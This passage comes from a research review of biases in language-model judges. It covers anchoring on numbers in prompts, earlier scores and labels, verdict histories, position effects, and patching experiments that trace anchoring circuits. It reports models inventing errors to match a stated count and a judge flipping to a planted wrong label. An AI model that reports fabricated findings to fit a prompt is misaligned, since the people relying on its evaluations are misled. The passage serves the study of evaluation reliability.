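A number in a prompt can have a much larger effect when it describes the material under review. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 four-sentence passages and asked them to list the language errors. A human annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One version of the prompt asked whether the text had errors. Others stated that it had "exactly" a certain number, which was correct, two too high or two too low.

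The error counts given in the high and low prompts differed by four. Between the two prompts, the number of errors reported changed on average by 3.74 for GPT-4o, 3.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 3.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.29 for GPT-5.4, which corresponds to anchoring indexes of 82% to 94%. The change was only 0.21 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt gave the inflated count, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in at least 93% of cases, and the Gemini models never did.

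A model may invent errors to reach the number stated in the prompt. When the prompt gave no count, GPT-4o found one of the four errors in a passage, correcting "theirselves" to "themselves". When told there were six, it listed the same correction and five false ones, four of which removed a space before a punctuation mark where the text had no space. Low counts lead models to report fewer errors. In another passage, where the annotator had marked four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 11 without a count and two when the prompt said there were two.

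A false number can bring a model's count closer to the truth. When given no count, GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors per passage, while the annotator had marked about five on average. When given the inflated count, it reported exactly two too many every time. Yang's score for count accuracy equals 1 when the reported number matches the true one, regardless of which errors the model lists. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58 with no count, 0.82 with the inflated count and 0.99 with the correct count.

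The model had not become better at proofreading. In a further test on 83 passages, the models wrote out the corrected text, which Yang compared with the corrections of two human annotators. Stating the true number of errors raised the average score for counting by 0.22, but the score for corrections by only 0.04. In the main test, a count that was too low helped GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 more than the true count did. GPT-5.4's correction score was 0.20 with either no count or the true count, and 0.28 with the low count. The scoring penalises false corrections more heavily than missed errors, so a model scores higher by reporting only the errors it is most confident about.

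Yang doesn't claim that this is anchoring in the psychological sense. The models may be following instructions, because a user who writes that a text has exactly six errors is asking for six. Yang also doesn't treat the Gemini models as resistant, because they reported two or three errors too few under every prompt, and a model that stops early will look unaffected by a high count.

The explanation makes little difference to someone evaluating models, because the prompt already contains part of the answer. Yang gives a real case from MEDIQA-CORR 2024, a competition in which systems looked for errors in clinical notes. Each note contained one medical error or none, and the organisers told their GPT-4 system this in its prompt.

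### Known answers, single questions and second thoughts

The Yang and Jhang experiments used different tasks and different versions of the models, but in both, GPT and Claude models followed a figure closely when the prompt presented it as true, and Gemini models followed it less. In Jhang's experiment, the same figure did not affect any of the three when it came from a random generator. A model's score with one kind of anchor therefore doesn't measure how suggestible the model is in general.

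The gap between familiar facts and invented quantities in Bose's tests suggests that a model's knowledge of a quantity affects anchoring at least as much as which model is used. Bose also cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro, which found only weak anchoring on factual quantities across eight models. For most of the eleven biases in that study, prompt wording added more uncertainty than random variation between answers did.

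A single question is a poor test of how far anchors move a model's estimates. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* compared five models on one pricing scenario, with 20 runs in each of two anchoring conditions. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 0.13 and GPT-4.5 had one of 0.06, while the other three models gave the same price every time. GPT-4o's average index on the SynAnchors comparison questions was 0.34, more than twice its index in the pricing scenario. The three models whose price never changed may be immune to anchors, or may have had a firm estimate of this product's price. Repeating the question 20 times cannot show which explanation is right, and identical answers add little to the first one.

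An anchor's effect can also appear later in a conversation, where experiments that stop after the first answer, as Jhang's and Yang's do, would miss it. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations (2026)* tested what happens when a user suggests a price and then questions the model's recommendation. After a single "Are you sure?", Claude often switched to the suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT revised its recommendations more cautiously. Pressure from the user probably explains part of the change, since the follow-up contains no number or new evidence, but the suggested price determines the new answer.

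## What happens inside a model when it anchors?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from other tokens to a token's state, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's state into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. A number early in the prompt can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries its influence to the final token. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the path this influence takes through the layers.

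### Activation patching

The basic method is activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state during one run with the corresponding part from another. Huang and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, in three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the whole conversation, including the anchor, and the researchers save the hidden states at every token and layer.
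2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial representations of selected tokens, such as the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question. This changes the probabilities of the answer.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one saved state, at one token and one layer. If the probabilities return toward those of the clean run, the answer depends on information in that state.

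They repeated the third step across tokens and layers. Before and after each restoration, they measured how far the answer's probabilities were from those in the clean run. They used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

On comparison questions, restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" made a clear difference, but only before the middle layers. In the attention parts, these words mattered about as much as the subject of the final question, and in the feed-forward parts they mattered less. The model's reply of "Higher" or "Lower" hardly mattered. Slot-machine numbers had a weaker influence than the question's subject and rarely mattered in the later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens mainly while the model is still combining neighbouring tokens into meaningful units.

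The experiment covered six comparison questions and four slot-machine questions, all chosen because the model had anchored on them. Ten questions can show that this pattern occurs in one model, but not how common it is. The experiment had no comparison set of questions where the anchor had no effect, so it can't separate anchoring from the ordinary processing of a number in a prompt. The divergence also doesn't show whether an answer moved toward the anchor or away from it.

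The anchor may also appear to lack influence in later layers because attention has already copied its information to later tokens by the middle of the network. Restoring the anchor's own state would then no longer help. The published results give only averages for most of the other tokens, which could hide such a transfer. "Shallow" may therefore describe only when the model reads the anchor, since the anchor's influence could last into later layers.

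### Attribution patching and the anchoring circuit

A model has far too many internal connections to patch one by one. Attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch from the difference between two runs and the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an internal value changes:

estimated effect = (value in one run − value in the other) × gradient

If a value differs by 0.5 between the runs and the output rises by 2 for each unit of that value, the estimated effect is 1. The estimate is accurate only if the output changes roughly linearly with the value, so a refined version averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts.

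Owusu and colleagues applied this method to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 multiple-choice questions. The clean run used the control prompt, which had Xs in place of the slot-machine number, and the corrupted run used the anchored prompt. They tracked the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matched the anchor. The anchor reduced this difference in all four models, by 0.12 to 7.10 on average.

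They ranked components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) and edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. They tested each ranking by keeping the top-ranked parts at their control values and giving everything else its value from the anchored run. If the top-ranked parts carry the anchor's influence, this should undo most of its effect on the logit difference. Edges worked much better than components, which suggests that anchoring depends more on particular routes through the network than on a few biased parts.

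The table shows how much of the anchor's effect disappeared when the researchers kept the top 5% of edges at their control values. They also tried edges ranked in the model's sibling, which is the instruction-tuned version of a base model or the base version of an instruction-tuned one. Values above 100% mean the correct option ended up further ahead than in the control run. Keeping random sets of the same number of edges at their control values removed almost none of the effect.

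| Model | Low anchor, own edges | Low anchor, sibling's edges | High anchor, own edges | High anchor, sibling's edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 29% | 100% | 110% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89% | 186% | 107% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 41% | 86% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 17% | 86% | 57% |

Each model processed low and high anchors through much of the same circuit. About two thirds of the selected edges were shared, and intervening on edges ranked with one anchor usually removed much of the other's effect. The edges transferred less reliably between sibling models, especially for low anchors, so an intervention designed for one version of a model would need retesting after further training.

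Most of the selected edges linked attention heads to each other, as most edges in the network do. But links between attention heads and feed-forward blocks made up 18% to 31% of the selected edges, compared with 4% to 5% of all edges. In the Llama models, the selected edges were concentrated in the earlier layers, consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding. In the Qwen models, they were in the middle and later layers, so anchoring does not depend mainly on early layers in every model.

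The circuit's function is less certain than its location. The tracked output is higher when a model picks the option that matches the slot-machine number, so the circuit may partly just match numbers. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with high anchors, changes in this output were only weakly related to changes in the average estimate (a correlation of 0.18). All the anchors were also random, so it is unclear whether the same edges carry any number from the prompt to the answer, including numbers the model should use. If they do, blocking them would also block evidence.

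### Which part of the prompt is responsible?

Valencia-Clavijo studied the same question using the outputs of six small open models. The largest, Llama-2-7B, has 7 billion parameters. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical model's expected answer was 7.17 percentage points higher after the high anchor, an anchoring index of about 0.13. The wheel-of-fortune experiment produced a gap of 20 points in people, though with a different question.

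To measure how much the anchor contributed, Valencia-Clavijo divided each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. The first three fields can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, one can add the anchor and record the change in the log-probability the model assigns to a given answer. The average of the eight changes is the anchor's Banzhaf value, a measure from the study of voting power.

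The two measures often disagreed. GPT-Neo-125M usually gave higher estimates after the high anchor, yet the anchor's average Banzhaf value was often lower. The measures can disagree because the reported Banzhaf value is an average over all 101 possible answers. If an anchor raised the log-probability of every percentage from 0 to 100 by the same amount, the Banzhaf value would rise but the estimate would stay the same. If it made high answers more likely and low ones less likely, the estimate would rise but the average Banzhaf value might not change. Valencia-Clavijo does not present the values as evidence of an internal mechanism.

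### Certainty protects an answer, whether or not it is right

Owusu and Feldman found that a model's certainty predicts how well it resists a slot-machine number, but its accuracy does not. Certainty here is the probability of the model's top answer before the anchor appears. Their six models were the base, instruction-tuned and distilled versions of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion. The distilled versions were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1.

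An increase of one standard deviation in certainty reduced the total variation distance by about 0.04, or 0.05 in an analysis that allowed for differences between questions and between language models. Accuracy was not a significant predictor in either analysis (p = 0.48 and p = 0.74). The main results held when Owusu and Feldman extended the test from 50 to 99 questions.

The link between certainty and resistance looked stronger after instruction tuning or distillation. Each base model showed some link on its own, but it almost vanished when the researchers pooled the two models' data. The same level of certainty apparently goes with different levels of resistance in the two base models, so certainty is a poor way to compare them.

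The way models turn logits into probabilities may explain much of this pattern. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and the anchor adds 1 to the logit of one of them. If that answer began with a probability of 50%, it rises to 73%. If it began at 5%, it rises only to 13%, and if it began at 1%, to less than 3%. The same change in the logit barely changes the probabilities of a model that was already confident. The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so a confident model may resist an anchor even if it has not identified the number as irrelevant.

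High anchors produced larger shifts than low ones, especially at medium certainty. In the two instruction-tuned models, high anchors raised the average estimate on 78% and 86% of questions, while low anchors lowered it on 64% and 50%. The analysis did not control for each anchor's distance from the model's original estimate. For quantities that can't fall below zero, a high anchor can be much further from that estimate than a low one, which could explain some of the difference. The later circuit study also found larger overall shifts after high anchors in all four of its models, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average estimate moved further toward low anchors.

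A model judge's stable grade is therefore not necessarily correct. Suppose a judge gives a flawed proof 5 out of 5 with a probability of 0.97. Rerunning it with different stray numbers in the prompt will probably produce a 5 every time, which shows only that the judge is certain. Another judge may correctly favour a 2 with a probability of only 0.4, so a stray number could change its grade. Sending uncertain grades to a human reviewer would catch many of the second judge's unstable grades but none of the first judge's confident mistakes. However, the experiment tested factual questions and random numbers, so it doesn't show that a confidently wrong judge would also ignore a good argument.

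It is unclear how far any of this applies to frontier models. Their weights are not public, so outside researchers can't patch these models. In Jhang's tests, random numbers had almost no effect on three commercial models, but two of them shifted their estimates almost halfway toward a figure from a source described as reliable. None of these tracing experiments used a figure presented as coming from a reliable source.

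### Why position matters

Order can affect a judgment even when the prompt contains no number, partly because causal attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. In a three-token prompt where every token divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see, each token contributes a third of the last token's state after one layer. After the second layer, the first token contributes 61%, the second 28% and the third 11%, because the states that the last token draws on already contain information from the first token.

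*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a network consists only of attention, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Real models don't behave this way, largely because they also have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a token's existing state instead of replacing that state. If each new state in the example were half the old state and half the output of attention, the shares after two layers would be 32%, 24% and 44%, leaving the middle token with the least influence.

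Position encoding, which tells the model where each token is, can further increase the influence of the end of the prompt. One method, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance. Another, RoPE, rotates the vectors used to calculate attention by an angle that depends on position, and tends to produce a weaker preference for nearby tokens. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in one theory and compares it with the measured influence of tokens in ten open models with 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

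The U-shape exists even before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. This is consistent with position encoding playing a role in trained models, because attention scores in an untrained network are random with or without RoPE. The trained network kept the broad U-shape, with added spikes at the boundaries between documents. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that a token's measured influence determines how accurately a model uses it.

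Training also affects how models use position. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 items. Models trained to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, while those trained to recall only the last few items favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled items in the middle least well. The preference for the beginning depended on the architecture, since it did not appear in T5, whose encoder lets every token attend to every other. It also disappeared when the researchers disrupted attention sinks, the early tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they contain.

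Wu and colleagues found a similar interaction in small attention networks. When the relevant item was equally likely to appear at any position during training, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. Accuracy became U-shaped only when the training data placed the relevant item at the beginning or the end. The architecture seems to create an initial bias that training can strengthen, weaken or redirect.

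This helps explain why models with similar architectures can favour different positions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that some judges favour the first score listed in a rubric and others the last. Attention alone doesn't determine which position a model favours. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models given long lists of options consistently chose early ones, even though they distributed their attention very differently.

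### Is there one mechanism for both?

The evidence doesn't support a single mechanism for anchoring and position bias. Both depend on attention to carry information through the network, and an anchor's position may affect how much influence it has. But the circuit study compared a slot-machine number with a row of Xs in the same place, so position can't explain the difference it measured. The study also averaged its behavioural results over 20 random orders of the answer options, so a preference for one place in the list can't explain the shift.

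Research on other biases in model judges suggests the same. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added irrelevant cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. In three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each type of cue shifted the hidden state in its own direction. Adding such a shift directly to the hidden state reproduced the biased scores, and reversing it restored the original ones. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of the effect. Even these similar cues produced distinct shifts, so anchoring and position bias probably do too, but the study did not test numeric anchors or order.

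A direct test would be to hold the edges that carry a slot-machine number at their control values and check whether the model still favours the same position when two answers swap places. If its position bias disappeared along with the anchoring, the case for a shared mechanism would be much stronger.

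## Does seeing an earlier score change the next grade?

To find out what a failing grade does to the next one, Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight model judges score the same 20 texts on their 0–5 scale. The texts were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five factual answers, all meant to be competent but not exceptional. Each judge saw every text under three conditions:

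- Plain. The prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision. The prompt also described the answer as a revision.
- Prior score. The prompt added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random between 0 and 3.99. Every prior score was therefore below the pass mark of 4.0.

The texts never changed, so a judge unaffected by the added lines would give the same average grade in all three conditions. The researchers called each judge 100 times per text and condition at each of four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its tokens. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score. The table compares the prior-score condition with the plain one.

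| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.00 | −5.7 |
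| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to −0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to 0.04 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower grades, and the drops were larger than the choice of texts would explain. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B was close to zero, and the rises in acceptance for the last two Llama models are small enough to be noise. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is wide because the size of its drop depended heavily on the text. All eight models came out before 2026, so the table doesn't show how current judges behave.

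The change in a judge's grades poorly predicts the change in its acceptance rate. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B lowered their grades by about the same amount, but Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate fell almost three times as far. The size of the fall depends on how many of a judge's grades start out just above 4.0.

In a system that sends failed drafts back for rewriting, a lower acceptance rate means more rounds. If each rewrite has an 80% chance of passing when the judge sees no earlier score, a draft needs 1.25 rewrites on average. If seeing the earlier score cuts that chance by 22 percentage points, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the draft needs about 1.7. Showing the judge a failing score therefore makes the draft more likely to fail again, even if the rewrite is good.

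Temperature made little difference to the effect, but the kind of text mattered. Across the eight judges, the average drop was about 0.3 points for summaries, factual answers and creative writing, but only 0.05 for code reviews. Kapetanovic and colleagues also checked whether the drop could be an artefact of high grades. A text that normally scores close to 5 has little room to rise, so any disturbance would tend to lower its grade. They looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text with a plain average between 3.0 and 4.5, where grades could move either way. The grade fell in 50 of them, and the average change was −0.23.

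### Anchoring, or a reaction to failure?

If the judges were anchoring, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the grade more than a prior score of 3.9. A judge that merely became stricter after any failure would lower its grade equally in both cases, because both scores mean that the previous attempt failed.

Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for the effect of a prior score in GPT-4.1's token probabilities for the first digit of the grade. They used the piece of creative writing whose average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36. Without a prior score in the prompt, the digit 5 had a probability of 0.926 and the digit 4 had 0.074. With a prior score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, the digit 4 had a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. The researchers call this pattern threshold-like because the large shift depended on the presence of a prior score and hardly at all on its value.

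The first digit misses smaller differences, however. The judge can give scores such as 4.3, and an average of 4.36 means that the digits after the decimal point must have varied. The same drop would appear if GPT-4.1 moved a quarter of the way from its own grade toward the prior score. Its grades would then range from about 4.0 after a prior score of 1.0 to about 4.7 after one of 3.9, and nearly all would begin with a 4. The probe's results therefore fit ordinary anchoring about as well as they fit a reaction to failure.

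GPT-4.1's grades followed the prior score on the summary used to test a warning to disregard earlier scores. When the prompt contained no warning, the grade rose by an average of 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. Grades averaged 4.25 when no prior score was shown, and the four prior scores averaged 2.48. If the judge moved its grades 27% of the way toward the prior score, the average would drop by 0.27 × (4.25 − 2.48), or about 0.48 points. The actual drop was 0.43, so anchoring alone could account for it.

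Two results suggest that a reaction to failure also plays a part. On the creative text, describing the answer as a revision lowered the average grade from 5.00 to 4.80, even with no score in the prompt. On the summary, the grade still fell by 0.46 after the warning had flattened the slope. Results from other judges do little to distinguish between the explanations. Llama-3.2-3B showed a weak version of GPT-4.1's pattern on its own test text, and the two larger Llama models barely reacted.

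Showing the judge prior scores above the grade it would give on its own would distinguish anchoring from a reaction to failure. If a judge would normally give a text 4.2, anchoring predicts that a prior score of 4.9 will raise the grade, while a reaction to failure predicts no change. The experiment included no such scores, so its results don't cover systems that regrade accepted work, such as audits.

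The attempt number may also have contributed to the drop, because a fourth attempt implies three earlier failures. The prompt presented the random scores as genuine, so the experiment shows that the second grade depends on the first, but not that the judges were irrational.

### Earlier labels in a compliance system

A label can influence a judge much as a score can. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. Humans had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. The system's original classifier, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, had agreed with the humans on 219 messages and disagreed on 222.

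GPT-4.1 then classified the 222 misclassified messages again. Without the original label, it corrected 21.6% of the errors (48 messages). When the prompt included the original, wrong label, it corrected 11.3% (25 messages). When the prompt described the message as a revision but didn't give the label, it corrected 23.0%, close to the rate without the label or that description.

Even without seeing the earlier label, GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 65.8% of these messages. Two models can make the same error because a message is hard to classify or because the human label is debatable. Showing GPT-4.1 the earlier label raised the share of repeated mistakes to 81.5%. GPT-4.1 was thus a weak check on these errors even without the earlier label, and seeing that label cut its corrections by about half.

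The researchers planted one of the two wrong labels at random on each of the 219 messages that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the planted label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without a label. Humans had judged none of the 219 messages compliant, so a planted "compliant" label could lead GPT-4.1 to clear a message that they had flagged.

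GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points, while its agreement with the planted label rose by 7.3 points, so the shift towards that label accounts for nearly all the lost accuracy. This is hard to explain as a general reaction to being told that a message had been checked before. Such a reaction might make GPT-4.1 less accurate, but there is no reason it would favour the planted label over the other wrong one.

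Every label in these tests was wrong, which makes the harm look larger than it would be in practice. The classifier was right about half the time in a task with three options, so its labels carried some information, and a correct label might help GPT-4.1 with a difficult message. The experiment shows that earlier errors become harder to remove, but because it has no condition with correct labels, it doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would be more or less accurate overall if it always saw the classifier's label.

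### Several scores in one answer

A judge's own earlier scores can also influence its later ones. To save money, many evaluators ask the model for several scores in one reply, such as one for each rubric item, so the earlier scores are in its context window when it writes the later ones.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate summaries of news articles. For each summary, GPT-4 gave scores from 1 to 10 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single reply. Coherence means how well the sentences fit together, and consistency means whether the summary agrees with the facts in the article. A summary can easily have one without the other. The correlation between the two scores was 0.315 in ratings by human experts and 0.979 in GPT-4's ratings, so GPT-4's consistency score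 added almost no information to its coherence score.

Carry-over could cause such a high correlation, but so could a judge forming one overall impression of a summary, which would lead it to give similar scores on every criterion even in separate conversations. The best test would be to ask for each score in a fresh context and compare the correlations.

Another of their measurements is indirect evidence of carry-over. When they sampled GPT-4's ratings repeatedly, the samples agreed with each other less than human experts did, scoring 0.587 against 0.659, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a judge's rating of the same summary changes that much from run to run, two ratings within one run should not match almost perfectly unless something links them, and the first score is an obvious candidate. But correlation and agreement are different statistics, so this comparison is only suggestive.

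Stureborg and colleagues also changed the order of the criteria, having GPT-3.5 Turbo rate coherence first, second, third or fourth. They compared its ratings with the experts' using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when second, 0.359 when third and 0.368 when fourth, so agreement with the experts was slightly lower when the model scored other criteria first. Both models date from 2023, and neither result shows how strongly a newer judge's scores depend on each other.

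### Grading a batch of documents

Stureborg and colleagues asked for several scores in one reply, all for the same summary. When a judge instead grades several different items together, its earlier grades can push the later ones in the opposite direction.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether models show threshold priming, an effect already found in people who grade search results. People who have just seen several poor documents tend to give the next one a higher grade than people who have just seen good ones. The study used ten search queries, such as "how long is life cycle of flea", and documents that human assessors had graded for relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight documents whose true grades were either all 3 or all 0. The documents that followed were the same in both cases and had a true grade of 2. The model graded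 the whole batch in one reply.

The table shows the average grade for these later documents across the ten queries. The shorter batches had four documents in each part, and the longer ones had eight.

| Model | Shorter batch, after relevant documents | Shorter batch, after irrelevant documents | Longer batch, after relevant documents | Longer batch, after irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
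| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

In the shorter batches, all four models graded the same documents 0.4 to 0.6 points lower, on a four-grade scale, after relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. In the longer batches, this gap grew for the GPT models, shrank for Llama-2-13B and reversed slightly for Llama-2-70B. It also varied with the query. On a question about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, GPT-4o gave higher grades after relevant documents in two of the three batch designs.

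The judge seems to have graded each document partly by comparison with its neighbours. Anchoring would have produced the opposite result, because high grades early in the batch would have pulled later grades up. Comparing documents would be reasonable on a relative scale, but the prompt defined each grade in absolute terms, from a passage unrelated to the query to one that contains the exact answer.

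Because the prompt contained the whole batch, the model had all the documents in context before it wrote its first grade. The contrast could therefore come from the text of the neighbouring documents, from the grades the model had just given them, or from both. An experimenter could separate these causes by showing the same documents with different grades already filled in.

### A history of approvals or rejections

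Some systems send items one at a time in the same conversation, so the judge sees its earlier verdicts. chutapp's *AMEL*, the code and data from a 2026 experiment, tests whether those verdicts bias the next one. The models answered yes or no to one of three questions: whether a piece of code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was a healthy choice. They answered either with no history or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, which were 90% "no" in one condition and 90% "yes" in another. The experiment eventually covered 12 models and 84,088 calls.

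According to the repository's summary, models shift toward the prevailing verdict in the conversation. The experiment's own numbers point in a different direction. They rest on this score:

bias score = probability of the history's main verdict with the history − probability of the same verdict without it

A positive score means that the model moved toward the history, and a negative score means that it moved away. The average score was negative, but both kinds of history made "yes" more likely. After histories of mostly "no", the score was −0.107, so "yes" became 10.7 percentage points more likely. After histories of mostly "yes", the score was +0.049, so "yes" became 4.9 points more likely.

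The token probabilities are consistent with this reading. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code without a history, its average probability of "yes" was 0.13, and this rose after both kinds of history. One of the most extreme cases was a comment that called someone's idea the dumbest the writer had ever heard. The model rejected the comment as inappropriate all ten times without a history, but approved it all ten times after seeing ten verdicts that were mostly rejections.

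Both histories share a shift of about 8 points toward "yes". "Yes" was also about 6 points more likely after rejections than after approvals, a contrast effect like the one Chen and colleagues found. These figures are rough because the averages for the two histories don't cover exactly the same items. In all three questions "yes" meant approval, so the shared shift could reflect a preference for the word or a more lenient standard.

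This reading changes the meaning of several other findings. The summary in chutapp's repository describes Qwen3 4B as "contrarian", but its positive score makes it the only model that clearly followed the history. The claim that negative histories cause more bias than positive ones would mean that rejections make a judge more lenient than approvals do. The evidence that mixing good and bad items prevents drift is weak, because the unmixed version put the clearly good items first and the clearly bad ones last. Rejections would have become more common even if the judge had no memory of its earlier verdicts.

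Other results survive because they depend mainly on the size of the shift:

- Five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as 50, for both kinds of history.
- In tests with two models, five one-sided verdicts had the same effect at the beginning of a 50-item history, at the end or spread throughout it.
- For the same two models, 50 questions of general knowledge shifted verdicts much less than 50 balanced evaluations did, by 5 points instead of 30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and by 18 instead of 45 for Llama-3.2-3B. What matters most is that the history contains evaluations, although a long conversation about something else can also have an effect.
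- The average shift was about three times as large on items where the model's verdict already varied from run to run as on items where it never did.

The majority verdict changed in 15.3% of the comparisons when the history was included. Some of those changes would have happened anyway, because each majority came from about ten answers sampled at a high temperature, and an uncertain model can approve six times in one set of ten and four times in the next. A second set of answers without the history would show how often that happens.

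### An earlier audit makes a judge more lenient

*Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) studied the effect of a single earlier evaluation with tighter controls. Its judges checked step-by-step maths solutions that humans had verified as correct, so any error a judge reported was a false alarm. Before some checks, the conversation contained a completed episode in which the same model had audited a solution to a different problem and then repaired any errors it found. In a control condition, it instead contained an exchange of the same length on a task that involved no auditing. The request to check the current solution was character-for-character identical in every case.

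The experiment used three open-weight models and five wordings of the request. The earlier audit lowered the false-alarm rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control. With the main wording, the rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 3.6 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 8.8 for Ministral-3-14B. The unrelated exchange had little effect by itself.

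They also compared audits that had found a real error with ordinary ones. Based on AMEL's findings, they expected more false alarms after an audit that found an error, since that is a negative verdict. Instead, Ministral-3-14B's false alarms fell by a further 4 to 6 points, depending on the wording. The other two models showed no consistent difference. The comparison was barely a test for Qwen3.6-27B, because 37 of its 50 "repairs" ended by declaring the solution correct.

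Mazaheri and Mazaheri conclude that their result contradicts AMEL. It contradicts AMEL's summary but fits AMEL's data, in which judges also approved more after rejections. The two experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of history, so their agreement on direction is some evidence for the effect. Nobody has yet shown why it happens. In Ministral-3-14B, most of the effect came from the audit's error report, while in the two Qwen models the text of the repair contributed more.

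A judge with fewer false alarms may have become better at recognising errors, or it may just report errors less often. To find out which, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also gave the judges 929 solutions that did contain an error. After an audit, the share of these errors that the judges caught fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points with the main wording. Across all 15 combinations, the judges needed stronger grounds before reporting an error, but did not clearly get better at telling good solutions from bad ones.

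The change mostly improved these judges' grading, because false alarms fell by more than the detection of real errors did. One of the researchers reviewed 50 of Ministral-3-14B's false alarms and found that 41 were simply wrong. In one, the model accepted a calculation of how many lemons five trees produce in ten years, then rejected the step because of its units. The same shift would make a judge worse if it already missed many real errors.

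Letting the Qwen models reason before they answered cut their false-alarm rates from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%. The earlier audit still removed between a sixth and a fifth of the remaining false alarms, but it no longer improved the models' overall accuracy because there were so few to remove.

The effect may not go in the same direction for every judge. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had excluded two Gemma models from the main analysis beforehand because telling the models to be strict or lenient hardly changed their verdicts. In one of them, Gemma-4-31B, the earlier audit increased false alarms by 1.6 points. A developer who keeps many evaluations in one conversation therefore can't assume which way the earlier ones will shift later grades, though grading each item in a fresh context avoids this problem.

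## Does the order of answers, criteria or evidence change the verdict?

Even in a fresh context, the two answers being compared, the scores in a rubric and the documents on a page of search results have to appear in some order, so one of each comes first.

### Swapping two answers

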